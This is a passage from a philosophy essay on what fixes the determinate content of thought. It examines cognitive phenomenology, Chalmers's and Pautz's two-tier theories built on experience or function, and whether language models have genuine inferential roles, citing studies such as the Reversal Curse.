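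Loar gives the fourth version in *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*. He thinks inferential roles are indispensable to content but "too blank" to be all there is to it, because a description of roles leaves out the liveliness of thinking. He imagines looking at a series of what look like identical lemons, thinking "that's yellow" of each, and then learning that some were hallucinations. All the thoughts pointed in the same way, whether or not there was an object. For Loar, this pointing is a feature of the experience, but what it picks out, if anything, depends on causal and social relations to the world.

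Loar's view gives the determinacy argument little support in the case of arithmetic. He accepts that having the role of "and" is enough to make a connective stand for conjunction, without any causal relation, and he presumes the same is true of mathematical concepts. On his account, experience explains how a thought can seem to be directed at a lemon, but it isn't what makes "plus" refer to addition.

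### A headache that goes with "plus"

Kripke rejected the idea that meaning addition by "plus" is a special experience. Suppose the woman gets a peculiar headache whenever she thinks of the plus sign. If she is asked for 68 plus 57, the headache doesn't help her decide whether to say 125 or 5, and she could have the same headache whichever answer she gave. As Pautz notes, Kripke was treating the experience of meaning something as a raw feel, like a depression that isn't about anything.

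Defenders reply that the experience of thinking, unlike a headache, has its content built in, as the experience of seeing something round seems to. Someone who sees a round thing doesn't first have a neutral sensation and then decide what shape it stands for. This is a fair answer to Kripke's comparison, but the experience of roundness presents the whole shape at once. An experience of addition would have to be about a function that covers infinitely many sums, and the example of roundness doesn't explain how a momentary experience could do that.

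Pitt argues that if PLUS and QUUS are different concepts, and concepts are types of experience, a thinker can tell by introspection which of them she is using. This conclusion depends on the second premise, which Kripke would not grant. Pautz asks how, even if the two experiences feel different, she could know that this one is the experience of addition. She has presumably never compared it with the other. To find out which function goes with it, she would want to look at how she uses "plus", and she would then be relying on her dispositions again.

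### Doing without an experience of thinking

Pautz objects that Graham, Horgan and Tienson don't justify their second premise. Philosophers have offered many physicalist answers to Quine and Kripke. To show that all these answers fail, Graham, Horgan and Tienson would have to examine each one or give a general reason, and they do neither.

His main objection is that the third premise overlooks sensory experience. If sights and sounds have contents that the physical facts alone don't fix, those contents and the roles of our thoughts might together be enough to make our thoughts as determinate as they actually are. The second premise would then be true and the third false.

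A hunter called Elmer sees a rabbit, attends to the whole animal, says "Lo, a rabbit" and imagines it for dinner. If someone raised Quine's doubts, he would insist that he meant the rabbit and not its parts. Pautz asks us to imagine a population exactly like ours in physical make-up, behaviour and sensory experience, but with no experience of thinking. Their Elmer also attends to the whole rabbit, and would insist on the same thing in the same words. According to the determinacy argument, his thoughts should be far less definite than our Elmer's. But nothing that either man could notice about himself, or that anyone else could notice about them, would suggest this.

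Pautz cannot imagine how life in that population would differ from ours. Strawson suggested that it would be very boring. Pautz replied that people with all our feelings and reactions would not be bored, and that boredom alone would hardly account for the loss of all the experiences of thinking we are supposed to have.

The same population is a problem for the first premise, or at least for its defence. Horgan and Graham say it is just obvious that thoughts have determinate content. Their counterparts would say so too and, on Horgan and Graham's own view, would be wrong about many of their own thoughts. If so, the fact that the premise seems obvious is poor evidence that it is true. One could then hold that beliefs close to perception have definite contents while beliefs about numbers or electrons do not.

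Pautz's reply works better for the concept of a rabbit than for the concept of addition. Elmer can attend to a whole rabbit, but nobody can see or hear an inaccessible number, so sensory experience cannot by itself distinguish addition from a function that differs from it only for such numbers. Pautz relies on Lewis's principles to distinguish them.

### A law for every concept

If the woman has an experience whose content is that 68 plus 57 is 125, we can ask why she has that experience and not one with a quus-like content. Her dispositions to use "plus" can't explain this, since the defenders think that these fit both contents. According to Pautz, the experience also can't just be a state of her brain. It is essential to the experience that it is true if and only if 68 plus 57 is 125. But we can describe a brain state completely, by saying which neurons fire and when, without mentioning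 numbers.

The remaining possibility is that the experience is distinct from the brain state but depends on it. There would then have to be a law linking one brain state to the experience of thinking about addition, another law linking a different brain state to the experience of thinking about friends, and so on for every content that anyone can grasp in this way. J. J. C. Smart objected in 1959 to laws that connect brain states with sensations, because they would stand apart from the rest of science and have no deeper explanation. Cognitive phenomenology would add a vast number of such laws. They would also be arbitrary, since nothing about a pattern of firing neurons makes it more suitable for addition than for a quus-like function.

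Pautz's complaint is that there would be too many unexplained laws. He cannot object to unexplained laws as such, because he accepts them for sensory experience. A defender might shorten the list by positing one law for each basic concept and a general law for combining concepts into thoughts. But the law for PLUS would still have to mention addition, and it would simply state what we wanted explained.

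Vague thoughts are a further difficulty for the appeal to experience. The content of "68 plus 57 is 125" is precise, but "democracy is in trouble" leaves it unclear which governments count as democracies and what counts as trouble. Philip Goff suggested to Pautz that some brain states produce experiences with precise contents and others produce experiences with vague ones. If so, nothing further explains why the second thought is vague. Someone who explains meaning by use can point out that people apply "democracy" confidently to some countries, withhold it from others and hesitate over the rest, and that no natural boundary runs through the cases where they hesitate. This seems the strongest of the three complaints, because roles explain something here that an appeal to experience doesn't.

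Identifying the experience of thinking with a functional property avoids the extra laws, and Kriegel has shown sympathy for this approach. But the experience then consists of the same causes, dispositions and inferences that other theories appeal to. As Pautz points out, calling them an experience doesn't make them fit fewer contents.

### Scrambled thoughts

Experiences of colour and of sound are different kinds, and either can change while the other stays the same. If the experience of thinking is a further kind, it should also be able to change by itself. Pautz describes such a case. Karl, now a prehistoric man without language, sees a rock flying at his head, is frightened and ducks. Besides seeing the rock, he has an experience of judging that something is coming towards him. Later a second rock comes, and everything is the same except that he instead has an experience of judging that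 there is only a giant, motionless red cube in front of him. He sees the rock, fears it and ducks as before. On the view that experience fixes the content of thought, he secretly thinks that he is facing a cube.

In another case, a modern Karl says "That is a vixen" whenever he sees a female fox, points to other vixens when someone asks what he means, and draws all the usual conclusions, but secretly thinks each time that the animal is a bachelor. In the arithmetical version, he has a quus-like thought on a single occasion, with no change in how he would use "plus" in any circumstances. Pautz also imagines an isolated brain whose only experience ever is of thinking that 68 plus 57 is 125. It has never seen two marbles or heard three notes, and it couldn't. Pautz finds all these cases impossible. He argues that thinking about 125 requires concepts of numbers, and that to have those one must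 at least be capable of experiencing some number of things.

Goff and Kriegel accept that thoughts can vary independently in this way. Goff says such cases are possible but strike us as absurd because the laws of nature rule them out and we find them hard to imagine. Pautz replies that one could defend round squares in the same way. He also thinks Goff's view leads to extreme scepticism, because whenever you say "68 plus 57 is 125" you might be having one of the stray quus-like thoughts without being able to tell.

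Kriegel adds that, in a second sense, Karl does believe that a rock is coming, and that the best interpretation of his behaviour and experience as a whole determines this belief. This makes the case less absurd but creates a problem for the theory. The belief that explains why Karl ducks comes from interpretation, while the thought about the cube, whose content the experience of thinking is supposed to fix, explains nothing he does.

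Michelle Montague and Siewert think that the experience of thinking something is distinct from the thinker's other experiences and dispositions but necessarily connected with them, so scrambling is impossible. Pautz agrees that scrambling is impossible but asks what explains the connection. On their view, an experience of thinking about bachelors requires particular inferences while an experience of red does not, and nothing further explains why. In the earlier paper, Pautz offers on their behalf a comparison with some philosophers' view that an electron's charge is more than its effects but could not exist without them. However, the laws of physics specify the effects of charge exactly, whereas nobody could say exactly which images and actions must go with the thought that there is a picture on the wall behind you.

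Pautz also appeals to the limits of thought without language. A man with no language can believe that there is food nearby, but not that there are exactly 167 things behind him. Experiences don't generally depend on language, so if thoughts were experiences, a neuroscientist should be able to give him the second belief by stimulating his brain. One could reply that the experience of thinking consists in hearing or seeing a sentence as having a certain meaning. But infants think some things without sentences, and the reply doesn't explain why only sophisticated thoughts should need them.

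Necessary connections between experiences and dispositions don't rule out every kind of scrambling. Suppose that nobody can have the experience of thinking about addition without being disposed to carry, to answer 125 and so on. This prevents an experience of thinking about foxes from replacing it. But according to the determinacy argument, the same dispositions also fit a quus-like function, so an experience of thinking about that function could still replace it. One could reply that these dispositions go only with the experience of addition, but then a person's dispositions would settle what she means after all, and the argument's second premise would be false. Or one could say that her brain state determines which of the two experiences she has, but that brings back the unexplained laws.

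### Beliefs that nobody is thinking about

The woman still believes that 68 plus 57 is 125 when she is asleep or thinking about lunch, though she then has no conscious experience of believing it. Most of anyone's beliefs at a given moment are like this. If content comes from experience, these standing beliefs must either derive their content from conscious states or have none.

John Searle thinks that an unconscious belief is a disposition to have a conscious thought, and takes its content from that thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Christopher Peacocke. A man might sincerely think, whenever the subject comes up, that women are as capable as men, but consistently treat them as less capable. We would normally say that he has an unconscious sexist belief, although the conscious thoughts he is disposed to have are the opposite. His behaviour seems to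 count for more than his experience of thinking in determining what he unconsciously believes.

Kriegel answers that an unconscious state has whatever content an ideal interpreter would give it. This interpreter is perfectly rational and knows all the facts about the world except those about borrowed content. The account gives the right result for the sexist because the interpreter considers his behaviour. It does so by adopting Lewis's method, and the experiences that matter most are now those of the interpreter, who need not exist.

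Strawson, Pitt and Mendelovici prefer to say that standing beliefs have no content. Strawson thinks that having a belief is only being disposed to have thoughts that do have content, so his disagreement with Searle may be partly about words. Pitt compares unconscious states to the states of a hard drive, which are not photographs even if the computer can produce photographs from them. He rejects borrowed or "as if" content because, he argues, a thought cannot be merely as if it had content, just as a sensation cannot be merely as if it were pleasant. He also considers whether we have experiences we are unaware of, which would allow unconscious thoughts to have content of their own, but finds the arguments for this inconclusive.

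Pitt still has to explain how someone can go to bed with a problem and wake up with the solution. He suggests that the brain processes that lead from one conscious thought to the next are purely formal but respect the contents of the thoughts they connect. Evolution or earlier conscious thinking may have set them up this way. The processes need not represent the rules of logic, just as the planets need not represent Kepler's laws to follow them. He may well be right, but then states without content, connected in the right pattern, can produce the same result as a long piece of reasoning. An inferentialist will say that such a pattern gives the states content.

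### Explaining and naming

Franz Brentano held that aboutness cannot be reduced to anything else. Pautz observes that this thesis secures determinate content without appealing to experience. One could hold that the woman's meaning addition is simply a basic fact, and that there is nothing it is like to mean it. Those who appeal to the experience of thinking, and don't reduce that experience to something functional, also accept a basic fact. They add that it has a feel, but the fact that content is determinate gives no reason to prefer their version to Brentano's.

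They would have a reason if the feel of an experience made its content intelligible, as it arguably does in perception. It is hard to conceive of someone having a reddish experience without thereby representing red, and anyone who knows what the experience is like knows which colour it presents. No one has described the experience of thinking about addition in a way that shows why it is about addition and not about a function that differs from addition only for numbers too large for us to work with. We can identify it only as the experience of thinking about addition. Pitt accepts this consequence and calls the relation between such an experience and the property it describes primitive. Horgan and Graham wrote in 2010 that a detailed account of how experience makes content determinate was still to come.

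Every theory has to leave something unexplained, and for Lewis that is naturalness. But naturalness is a single standard that applies to all concepts, and it gives at least a rough reason why "plus" should mean addition rather than quaddition. The experience of thinking, even if it exists, gives no such reason, because appealing to it in this case only restates that we determinately mean addition, which is what it was supposed to explain.

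## Can a small set of basic contents plus inference do the work?

Putnam's permutation argument is much weaker if a few of a thinker's concepts already have fixed contents. Two-tier theories take advantage of this by explaining a small set of basic contents in one way, usually through perception, and the rest through inference or interpretation.

According to Chalmers, such theories have revived a project that stalled in the mid-1990s, when no single theory seemed to work for both perception and concepts such as DEMOCRACY. In a 2017 book, Karen Neander offered a theory of perceptual content alone and left concepts for later work. Other philosophers have since built theories of concepts on her theory or on their own theories of basic content.

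The idea goes back at least to Bertrand Russell, who thought that we build all our concepts from simple ones, and that we have each simple concept because we are directly acquainted with what it stands for. But hardly any concept has a definition that survives counterexamples. Philosophers used to define knowledge as justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier described cases in which someone has a justified true belief but not knowledge. Chalmers points out that these cases refuted the definition only because nearly everyone agreed that the people in them lacked knowledge. People can often tell whether a concept applies to a well-described case even if they can't define the concept.

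In 1955, Carnap proposed using this ability. To find out what someone means by "horse", we describe possible cases to her, or show her pictures or films, and ask whether each case includes a horse. The possible cases she would accept give the meaning of her word. The method works only if she already understands the descriptions and pictures, so it can't explain all content. But it might explain the second tier, if something else explains the first.

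### Assigning a content

A scenario, in Chalmers's terms, is a way the world might turn out to be. A concept's primary intension is a function from each scenario to what the concept applies to there. For WATER, it gives H2O in a scenario like Earth and XYZ in one like Twin Earth, so Oscar's and his twin's WATER concepts have the same primary intension. Chalmers hopes that inferential roles inside the head fix the primary intension, and that the primary intension and the surroundings together fix reference. Like Block, he counts only roles inside the head, but he wants them to explain truth conditions, which Block left to a separate theory.

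One could define a primary intension by what a thinker would conclude from a complete description of each scenario. Nobody could take in such a description, so Chalmers looks for a way to use the inferences that people really are disposed to make. It has four steps:

1. Fix the contents of the basic concepts by some other means.
2. Take a new concept and collect the a priori inferences (those that need no support from observation) that the thinker is disposed to make between thoughts that contain it and thoughts that contain only basic concepts.
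3. Say what the new concept applies to in each scenario, in such a way that none of these inferences ever leads from a truth to a falsehood.
4. Use the new concept, along with the basic ones, to fix concepts further up.

If several contents pass the third step, it is indeterminate which of them the concept has.

Suppose the concepts UNMARRIED and MAN already have contents, and a woman infers "he is a bachelor" from "he is an unmarried man" and vice versa. If the extension of BACHELOR left out an unmarried man in any scenario, her first inference would lead to a falsehood there. If it included a married man, her second inference would. Only one content for BACHELOR therefore makes both inferences preserve truth in every scenario. She may also infer that a bachelor's flat is untidy, but that inference doesn't help fix the content, because she learned it from observation.

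The inferences must preserve truth in every scenario, not just the actual one. If every creature with a heart has a kidney, we could take a new word for creatures with hearts to mean "creature with a kidney" and no inference would go wrong in practice. But some inferences would fail in a scenario where a creature has a heart but no kidney.

### Knowing the time

Few concepts are as easy as BACHELOR, so Chalmers allows two kinds of inference. No further information can overturn a strict inference, whereas a defeasible inference is reasonable but further information can overturn it. He illustrates this with KNOWLEDGE, for which he suggests rules like these:

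1. If a claim is false, the person doesn't know it (strict).
2. If she doesn't believe it, she doesn't know it (strict).
3. If it is true and she believes it with justification, she knows it (defeasible).
4. If her belief rests on a falsehood, she doesn't know it (strict).
5. If it is only by luck that her belief is true, she doesn't know it (defeasible).

We go through the rules in order, and the first strict rule that applies settles the case. If no strict rule applies, the last defeasible rule that applies settles it. Suppose a woman sees that a clock in a shop shows three and believes that it is three o'clock.

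| Case | Rules that apply | Does she know? |
|---|---|---|
| It is really four o'clock | 1 | No |
| It is three and the clock works | 3 | Yes |
| It is three, but the clock stopped twelve hours ago | 3, then 4 | No |
| It is three and the clock works, but she happened to look at the only one in the shop that does | 3, then 5 | No |

In the third case she has a justified true belief, but it rests on the false assumption that the clock is running. The fourth case is more doubtful, and since the rule about luck is defeasible, a further rule could reverse the answer. The five rules also leave some cases open. If somebody always just senses the correct time but has no reason to trust the feeling, her belief is true and not lucky, but arguably not justified. None of the rules then applies, and unless there are more rules, it is indeterminate whether she knows the time.

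Chalmers derives a primary intension from a thinker's dispositions by first using her strict inferences to narrow down the candidates. He then chooses the remaining candidates on which her defeasible inferences preserve truth in as many scenarios as possible. He gives more weight to an inference that overrides another, as the rule about falsehoods overrides the rule about justified true belief. He admits that this requires some way of measuring sets of scenarios and much further work.

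He also limits his account to people who have mastered a concept, not people like Burge's patient, who rely on others to know what arthritis is. He claims that the right dispositions are enough to give a concept its content, but not that they are necessary for having the concept.

### Addition from successor

Chalmers thinks quus is a problem for theories on which dispositions fix all content, but not for his own, because he can put the concept of successor in the base. If we write S(y) for the successor of y, the next number after it, two standard equations define addition:

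x + 0 = x

x + S(y) = S(x + y)

According to the second equation, adding the next number gives the next result. Since 68 plus 56 is 124, 68 plus 57 must be the number after 124. Quus breaks this equation, because 1 quus 56 is 57 but 1 quus 57 is 5 rather than 58. If we move the point at which quus departs from addition to a number too long for anyone to read, quus breaks the equation there instead. Addition is the only function that satisfies both equations for every number. So a woman who finds both equations compelling means addition, although she will never reach the numbers on which a quus-like function would give a different answer. Her dispositions can be finite because the concept of successor already covers every number.

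Kripke's sceptic will ask what makes her concept SUCCESSOR refer to the successor function. She can give the next number only for numbers small enough for her to process. Perhaps she has always meant "quuccessor", which gives the next number up to some enormous cut-off and 5 beyond it. If S means quuccessor, the two equations no longer define addition.

So the reply moves the problem, but also makes it smaller. Similar equations define multiplication in terms of addition and powers in terms of multiplication, so if we can fix what "successor" means, we don't need a separate answer for the others. Successor also has simple rules of its own, such as that no two numbers have the same successor. Quuccessor breaks this rule, because it makes 5 follow both 4 and the numbers beyond the cut-off. The sceptic can avoid this by also reinterpreting "number" or "every", but Murzi and Topey argued that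 our inferences allow only reinterpretations that keep the pattern of the numbers.

Chalmers suggests two possible sources for the content of SUCCESSOR. One is the concept's own inferential role, as with AND, but he accepts that some of the standard problems for inferentialism would then return. The other is a kind of intellectual acquaintance with things like the successor relation. Appealing to acquaintance, like appealing to a supposed experience of addition, doesn't explain how a finite mind could be acquainted with a relation that connects infinitely many numbers.

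### Choosing the privileged inferences

Smith forgets to carry, so she answers 28 for 19 plus 19. On Chalmers's theory, we can say that she means addition and is mistaken if she also accepts the two equations, because these make the answer 38. But she may find her column method just as compelling as the equations, and no function fits both, so we need a reason to count the equations and ignore the column method.

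Whether an inference is a priori seems to depend on the contents of the thoughts involved, so we can't help to fix those contents by saying that the equations are a priori and the column method is a mistake. This is the familiar circularity objection, applied to the choice of inferences. Chalmers considers three psychological ways to pick out the right inferences without mentioning what they are about. They might be the inferences that a thinker finds compelling without relying on anything else she accepts, which is Peacocke's idea, the ones she would never give up, or the ones that have a distinctive feel.

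He recognises that none of these marks is reliable. A gambler may find it compelling that black is due after a long run of red, refuse ever to give up the belief, and feel that it is as obvious as arithmetic feels to others. The third mark, this feeling of obviousness, would also bring experience back into the second tier, though only to pick out which inferences count.

The class of inferences is also hard to define. It has to be narrow enough to exclude what people have merely learned about cats or bachelors, but wide enough that people who have mastered a concept make some of the inferences in it. Chalmers calls this problem the most serious objection to his theory, and says he is far from entirely confident that the theory can succeed.

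On the interpretivist view Williams (2021) defends in *Reply to Critics*, concepts have whatever contents make the thinker most rational overall, given her evidence and her dispositions to act. An interpretivist therefore doesn't need a privileged class, and can treat Smith's method as a slip if that makes the best sense of everything else she does with numbers. Williams also doubts that anyone has a general way to match concepts with their key inferences. He thinks there may be neat rules for "and", but expects CAT, GAME and CARBURETTOR to be messier.

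Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, concedes that not having to define the class may be an advantage. But he notes that Williams explains particular concepts, such as the logical ones and WRONG, by their inferences. He also thinks that Williams's approach replaces one hard task with another, that of explaining, without using normative terms, what makes a thinker rational.

### What goes at the base

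Chalmers's theory is about how to add concepts to a base, and it would work in much the same way whatever fixed the contents in the base. Whether roles need help from experience to fix meaning therefore depends largely on what fixes those contents.

Neander and Williams hold that biological function fixes the basic contents. Pautz (2021) illustrates their view with a woman who sees a ripe tomato and picks it. She is in an inner state that represents something red and round because its function is to be caused by such things. Another state has the function of making her hand move in a certain direction. Williams then interprets the states that come between perception and action. The woman is credited with believing that a tomato is there, because what she perceives gives her a reason to believe it. Believing that a lump of mud is there and wanting to eat mud would also explain her movement,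 but would make her less rational. Nothing in this explanation refers to what it is like to see a tomato.

However, a base of biological functions leaves open what a thinker's thoughts about distant space mean. Williams points out that her perception and action only ever concern a limited region around her, which he calls a bubble. We could interpret her thoughts about space normally inside the bubble and bizarrely outside it, and nothing she sees or does would count against this. Chalmers suggests that perception could fix a concept such as ONE METRE APART, which she can then apply repeatedly. Even if she can see only 100 metres, she can think about something 200 metres away by chaining single metres together.

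This is the successor reply with metres in place of numbers, and Williams answers much as the sceptic did. If a perceptual state gets its function from its history, it gets it from events in the surroundings of the thinker and her ancestors. A bizarre relation that matched being one metre apart throughout that region but differed elsewhere would probably fit the history equally well. Williams rules out such relations by appealing to rationality. They don't explain anything, so a thinker who used them to explain what she observes would be less reasonable than one who used ordinary distances.

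Pautz replaces biological function with sensory experience and builds on it in stages. The experiences in his base present only things like colours, shapes, movements and sounds. He then adapts Lewis's method of interpretation to cover the beliefs and desires of someone without language, such as the prehistoric Karl. When Karl repeatedly picks out three shells and strings them into a necklace, his experience gives him a reason to believe that there are three, and on the best interpretation he does believe this.

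Now suppose a hidden mechanism makes Karl wave his arms whenever he is near exactly 167 shells. We could say that he believes there are 167 and wants to wave at 167, or that he believes there are 168 and wants to wave at 168. A pile of 167 shells looks the same to him as a pile of 168, so his experience doesn't favour either interpretation. According to Pautz, this is why nobody can have beliefs about large exact numbers without language.

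The third stage explains how words get meanings that go beyond such beliefs. The first few number words express beliefs that Karl's people already have. For the rest, the people intend each new word in the counting sequence to refer to the next number. Once they have numerals, they introduce "+". They use it only a finite number of times and sometimes make mistakes, but the simplest or most natural rule that fits their use is to accept "x + y = z" when z is the sum of x and y. In the last stage, Karl comes to believe that 68 plus 57 is 125 by understanding and accepting a sentence with that meaning.

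Pautz thus uses experience to fix the contents of thoughts about three shells, and naturalness to rule out quus. Like Chalmers, he also relies on the idea of the next number. Experience is essential to his theory, but it is not what makes "plus" mean addition.

Angela Mendelovici also starts from experience. As Chalmers describes her theory, a mental state has an immediate content, which comes from what it is like to be in that state and is often very thin, and a derived content, which depends on how the thinker can "cash out" the state in immediate contents. For example, someone might cash out a thought about democracy in thoughts about people voting, and cash these out in turn. Chalmers counts this as a kind of inferentialism. In *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions*, Mendelovici adds that we have beliefs because we ascribe contents to ourselves or to our mental states. In her words, "we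 make them up, but in so doing, they come to exist". Her theory explains how a belief can have a content that no experience has, but it doesn't obviously help with quus. A person can cash out "plus" for only a limited number of sums, and if she ascribes to herself a belief about addition, we can still ask what makes it a belief about addition rather than quus.

Chalmers's base includes concepts of colour, space, time, consciousness, number and law, as well as "I" and "now". The concept RED might get its content from experiences of red, when we take such an experience at face value. He leaves room for others to explain the contents of perception by biological function, but doubts that this would succeed. He suspects that our acquaintance with colours and with our own experiences is a basic kind of intentionality that we can't explain in other terms.

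### Two planets

The case for an experiential base is strongest for colours. Pautz argues for it with two thought experiments. On black-and-white earth, every object has a black or white surface and contains a smaller object that nobody can reach. Black objects contain red ones, white objects contain green ones, and a very fast chemical process maintains this pairing. When Karl, whose species evolved there, looks at a black object, we can say his visual system is responding to the black surface. We can also say it is responding to the red object inside, and that the surface is only an intermediate cause, like the light that reaches his eyes. The physical facts don't seem to favour either description.

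In the second case, Harry comes from Earth, where a certain brain state has the function of responding to the blue of the sky. Sally comes from Inverted Earth, where the sky is yellow and the same brain state has the function of responding to yellow. They meet on a third planet, Middle Earth, and have a son, Karl, who has no eyes but a complete visual cortex. Karl goes into that brain state and hallucinates a colour. The state has the function of responding to blue in his father's population and to yellow in his mother's, so it is unclear which function it has in Karl.

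Pautz thinks it makes no sense to say that it is indeterminate what Karl's experience is like. On black-and-white earth he must have either a blackish experience or a reddish one. Pautz also holds that what an experience is like can't be separated from what it represents, so what Karl's experience represents must be determinate too. It would be arbitrary to insist that his brain's relation to the surface counts and its relation to the core doesn't, because the two relations are so similar.

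Pautz concludes that being conscious of a colour is a relation that depends on what happens in the brain but is not identical with any physical relation. He imagines a Robot Karl who behaves like Karl but doesn't stand in this relation to anything, and says that many interpretations of the robot would be equally good.

A defender of biological functions could deny that an experience represents whatever its character suggests, as Williams does in reply to a related case. Suppose an exact duplicate of a woman looking at a tomato forms by chance in a world with no other living things. Nothing in the duplicate has a function, since she has no history, but according to Pautz she still has an experience that represents a round thing and a reason to believe that one is there. Williams denies both that she has this reason and that her experience has any content that depends only on her internal state.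 He admits that he finds this hard to accept. But he finds it equally hard not to think that her reddish experience is *supposed* to be caused by something red, which is certainly false on his theory of functions.

Williams could then say either that the duplicate has the same experience without its content, or that she doesn't have the same experience. He doesn't say which. If he chooses the first, he can say that what the experience of the Karl on black-and-white earth is like is determinate, but which colour it represents is indeterminate. He would then have to accept that it is also indeterminate whether Karl has a reason to believe that something black is there or that something red is there.

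That may be tolerable, because the two colours always occur together on that planet and nobody can reach the cores, so it makes no difference to anything Karl does. The same is true of whether our neighbours talk about rabbits or rabbit stages. The second option is harder to defend, because it would make what an experience is like depend on the history of a species. Pautz cites decades of research on the senses as evidence that internal processing fixes what we experience.

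Philosophers also dispute whether experience by itself represents anything beyond itself. David Papineau holds that sensory experiences are only correlated with conditions in the world, and could have been correlated with different ones. Mendelovici argues in *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience* that they are essentially representational. In her example, as Papineau reports it, a brain in a vat has an experience of a yellow ball whenever the computer that feeds it is in a certain state. If experiences represented whatever they are correlated with, the brain would be right about its surroundings, but Mendelovici thinks it is plainly mistaken about something. Papineau replies that she is taking it on faith that a content can point beyond itself.

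Neither planet raises doubt about numbers. If every object on black-and-white earth has one core, three objects have three cores, so Karl is right on either interpretation when he counts three things. Even if Pautz is right about colour, we need a separate argument to show that thoughts about addition depend on experience.

### Numbers without sensation

Pautz claims that nobody can have concepts of numbers without being able to experience some number of things. This is a plausible account of how children learn to count, but it is less clear that nobody could acquire number concepts in another way.

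Pautz (2021) also asked what, on Williams's theory, makes "plus" mean addition. Bizarre properties are bad at explaining what we observe, but we don't use "plus" to explain what we observe. Williams answers that he would start from logic, as Crispin Wright and other followers of Gottlob Frege do. They introduce the concept of number with the single principle that the number of Fs is the same as the number of Gs if and only if we can pair off the Fs with the Gs with none left over. We can define pairing off with logical words such as "every", "some" and "the same as". Zero is then the number of things that are not identical to themselves, since there are none. One is the number of things identical to zero, and two is the number of things identical to zero or one.

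One number is the successor of another if removing one thing from a collection that has the first number leaves a collection that has the second. This definition supplies the concept that Chalmers's reply to quus needs. It also makes the sceptic's task harder. He earlier replaced "count" with "quount", but pairing off doesn't involve counting, so he would now have to reinterpret "every" or "the same as".

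Critics of this approach doubt that the principle about pairing belongs to logic, because it implies that there are infinitely many objects. Whether or not the principle belongs to logic, none of these definitions refers to a sensation.

Williams also disagrees with Pautz about large numbers. He imagines a creature without language that watches sheep enter a pen, remembers each one, and closes the gate after the eleventh. If the flock changes, so does the number it waits for, which suggests that it wants a certain number of sheep in the pen and isn't reacting automatically. Williams sees no reason why a creature with a vastly better memory couldn't do the same with millions. Its belief about the total would come from its memory of each sheep, so it would have a reason to believe the total was that number and not the next one. By contrast, the mechanism that made Karl wave his arms at 167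 shells was not connected to anything else he remembered or wanted.

Pautz could say that a creature without any experience wouldn't understand "every" or "the same as" either, since he holds that all understanding depends on experience. But on his own account, once sentences have contents, our practices of inference can fix the meanings of the logical words. Experience would then be needed only to give those first sentences their contents. He would still have to explain why biological function couldn't do this instead, since the planet cases show indeterminacy only about which colour a state represents.

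## Do language models have inferential roles of the right kind?

An inferential role need not belong to a living thing. Lewis was willing to interpret a pocket calculator, and a language model gives us much more to interpret, since it can use nearly every word of English. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that such models probably get meaning in the same basic way that human concepts do. On their view, a concept's meaning, in a person or a model, lies mainly in how internal states relate to one another.

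Piantadosi and Hill use the example of a postage stamp. We can imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps too small to see, or stamps of scent that intelligent ants might use. No physical feature seems essential, and nobody who learned the word had considered all these cases. In each case, roughly, you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that somebody will deliver the letter. The concept STAMP therefore depends on PAYMENT, LETTER and DELIVERY, and when credit cards appeared, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role, important for some concepts but not others.

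They think text can teach these relations because people who have the concepts wrote it. In the same way, one can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, because gravity produced the movement. If so, knowing that a model was trained to predict text doesn't tell us which relations it learned. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) call it the "redescription fallacy" to assume that a system trained to predict the next token can do nothing else. But rejecting this assumption doesn't show that a model has inferential roles. To find out whether it does, we have to look at what the trained model does.

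### Similarity, regularity and inference

Much of Piantadosi and Hill's evidence concerns similarity. A language model represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors. Researchers usually measure the similarity of two vectors u and v by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two word vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and it is the same whichever vector comes first. But inference often works in only one direction. We can infer "Felix is an animal" from "Felix is a cat", but not the other way round. We also use "hot" and "cold" in much the same contexts, such as when describing soup, weather or receptions, so their vectors are likely to be close, but nobody should infer from "the soup is hot" that it is cold.

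Regularities in text also differ from inferential roles. A model learns to continue "Curiosity killed the" with "cat", to use Millière and Buckner's example, but it doesn't conclude anything about a cat. Piantadosi and Hill hold that once a model finds it probable that people affix stamps to letters, it has acquired part of the role of STAMP. That doesn't follow, because a high probability for a phrase may reflect only how often people write it. And anyone who understands the word "bachelor" would agree that a bachelor has elbows, but people seldom write down something so obvious.

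The classical theories require dispositions to infer. Block's arrow means "if ... then" because of its effects in combination with other sentences, including combinations that never occur. The truth table for "and" follows from the inferences a thinker makes, and could not be derived from a table of similarities. Harman's example of bathing in Coca-Cola showed that a thinker must also be able to use familiar concepts in new thoughts. So the test for a model is whether it draws the right conclusions from premises it has never encountered together.

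Millière and Buckner doubt that learned correlations are enough. They point out that Block's roles run from sensory input to bodily movement, and that a model might only simulate such roles. They also use Nicholas Shea's distinction between transitions that depend on particular contents, such as the one from "curiosity" to "cat", and procedures that work the same way whatever the contents, such as inferring Q from P and "if P then Q".

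Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, raise a different objection. A model might obey both rules for "and" perfectly, but an electronic AND-gate, which gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high, has the same structure and doesn't mean conjunction. The same gate computes "or" if we let a low voltage stand for truth. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that obeying the rules gives a model the concept of conjunction only if the expressions on either side of "and" already express propositions. This seems right, and the derivation of the truth table made the same assumption about P and Q. But the same condition applies to a circuit of neurons. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have separate reasons, to do with intentions and reference, for denying that anything in a model expresses a proposition. Their objection therefore concerns whether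 a role gives a model content, and leaves open whether the model has the role.

### Facts that worked in one direction

The best-known evidence that models lack inferential dispositions comes from Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3, training the finished model further on small sets of texts that stated invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. Each set had 30 facts, each paraphrased 30 times, with the name and description always in the same order. When the description came first in training, the largest model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first in training and the model was given the description, it assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Adding other facts in both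 orders, as a hint, did not help.

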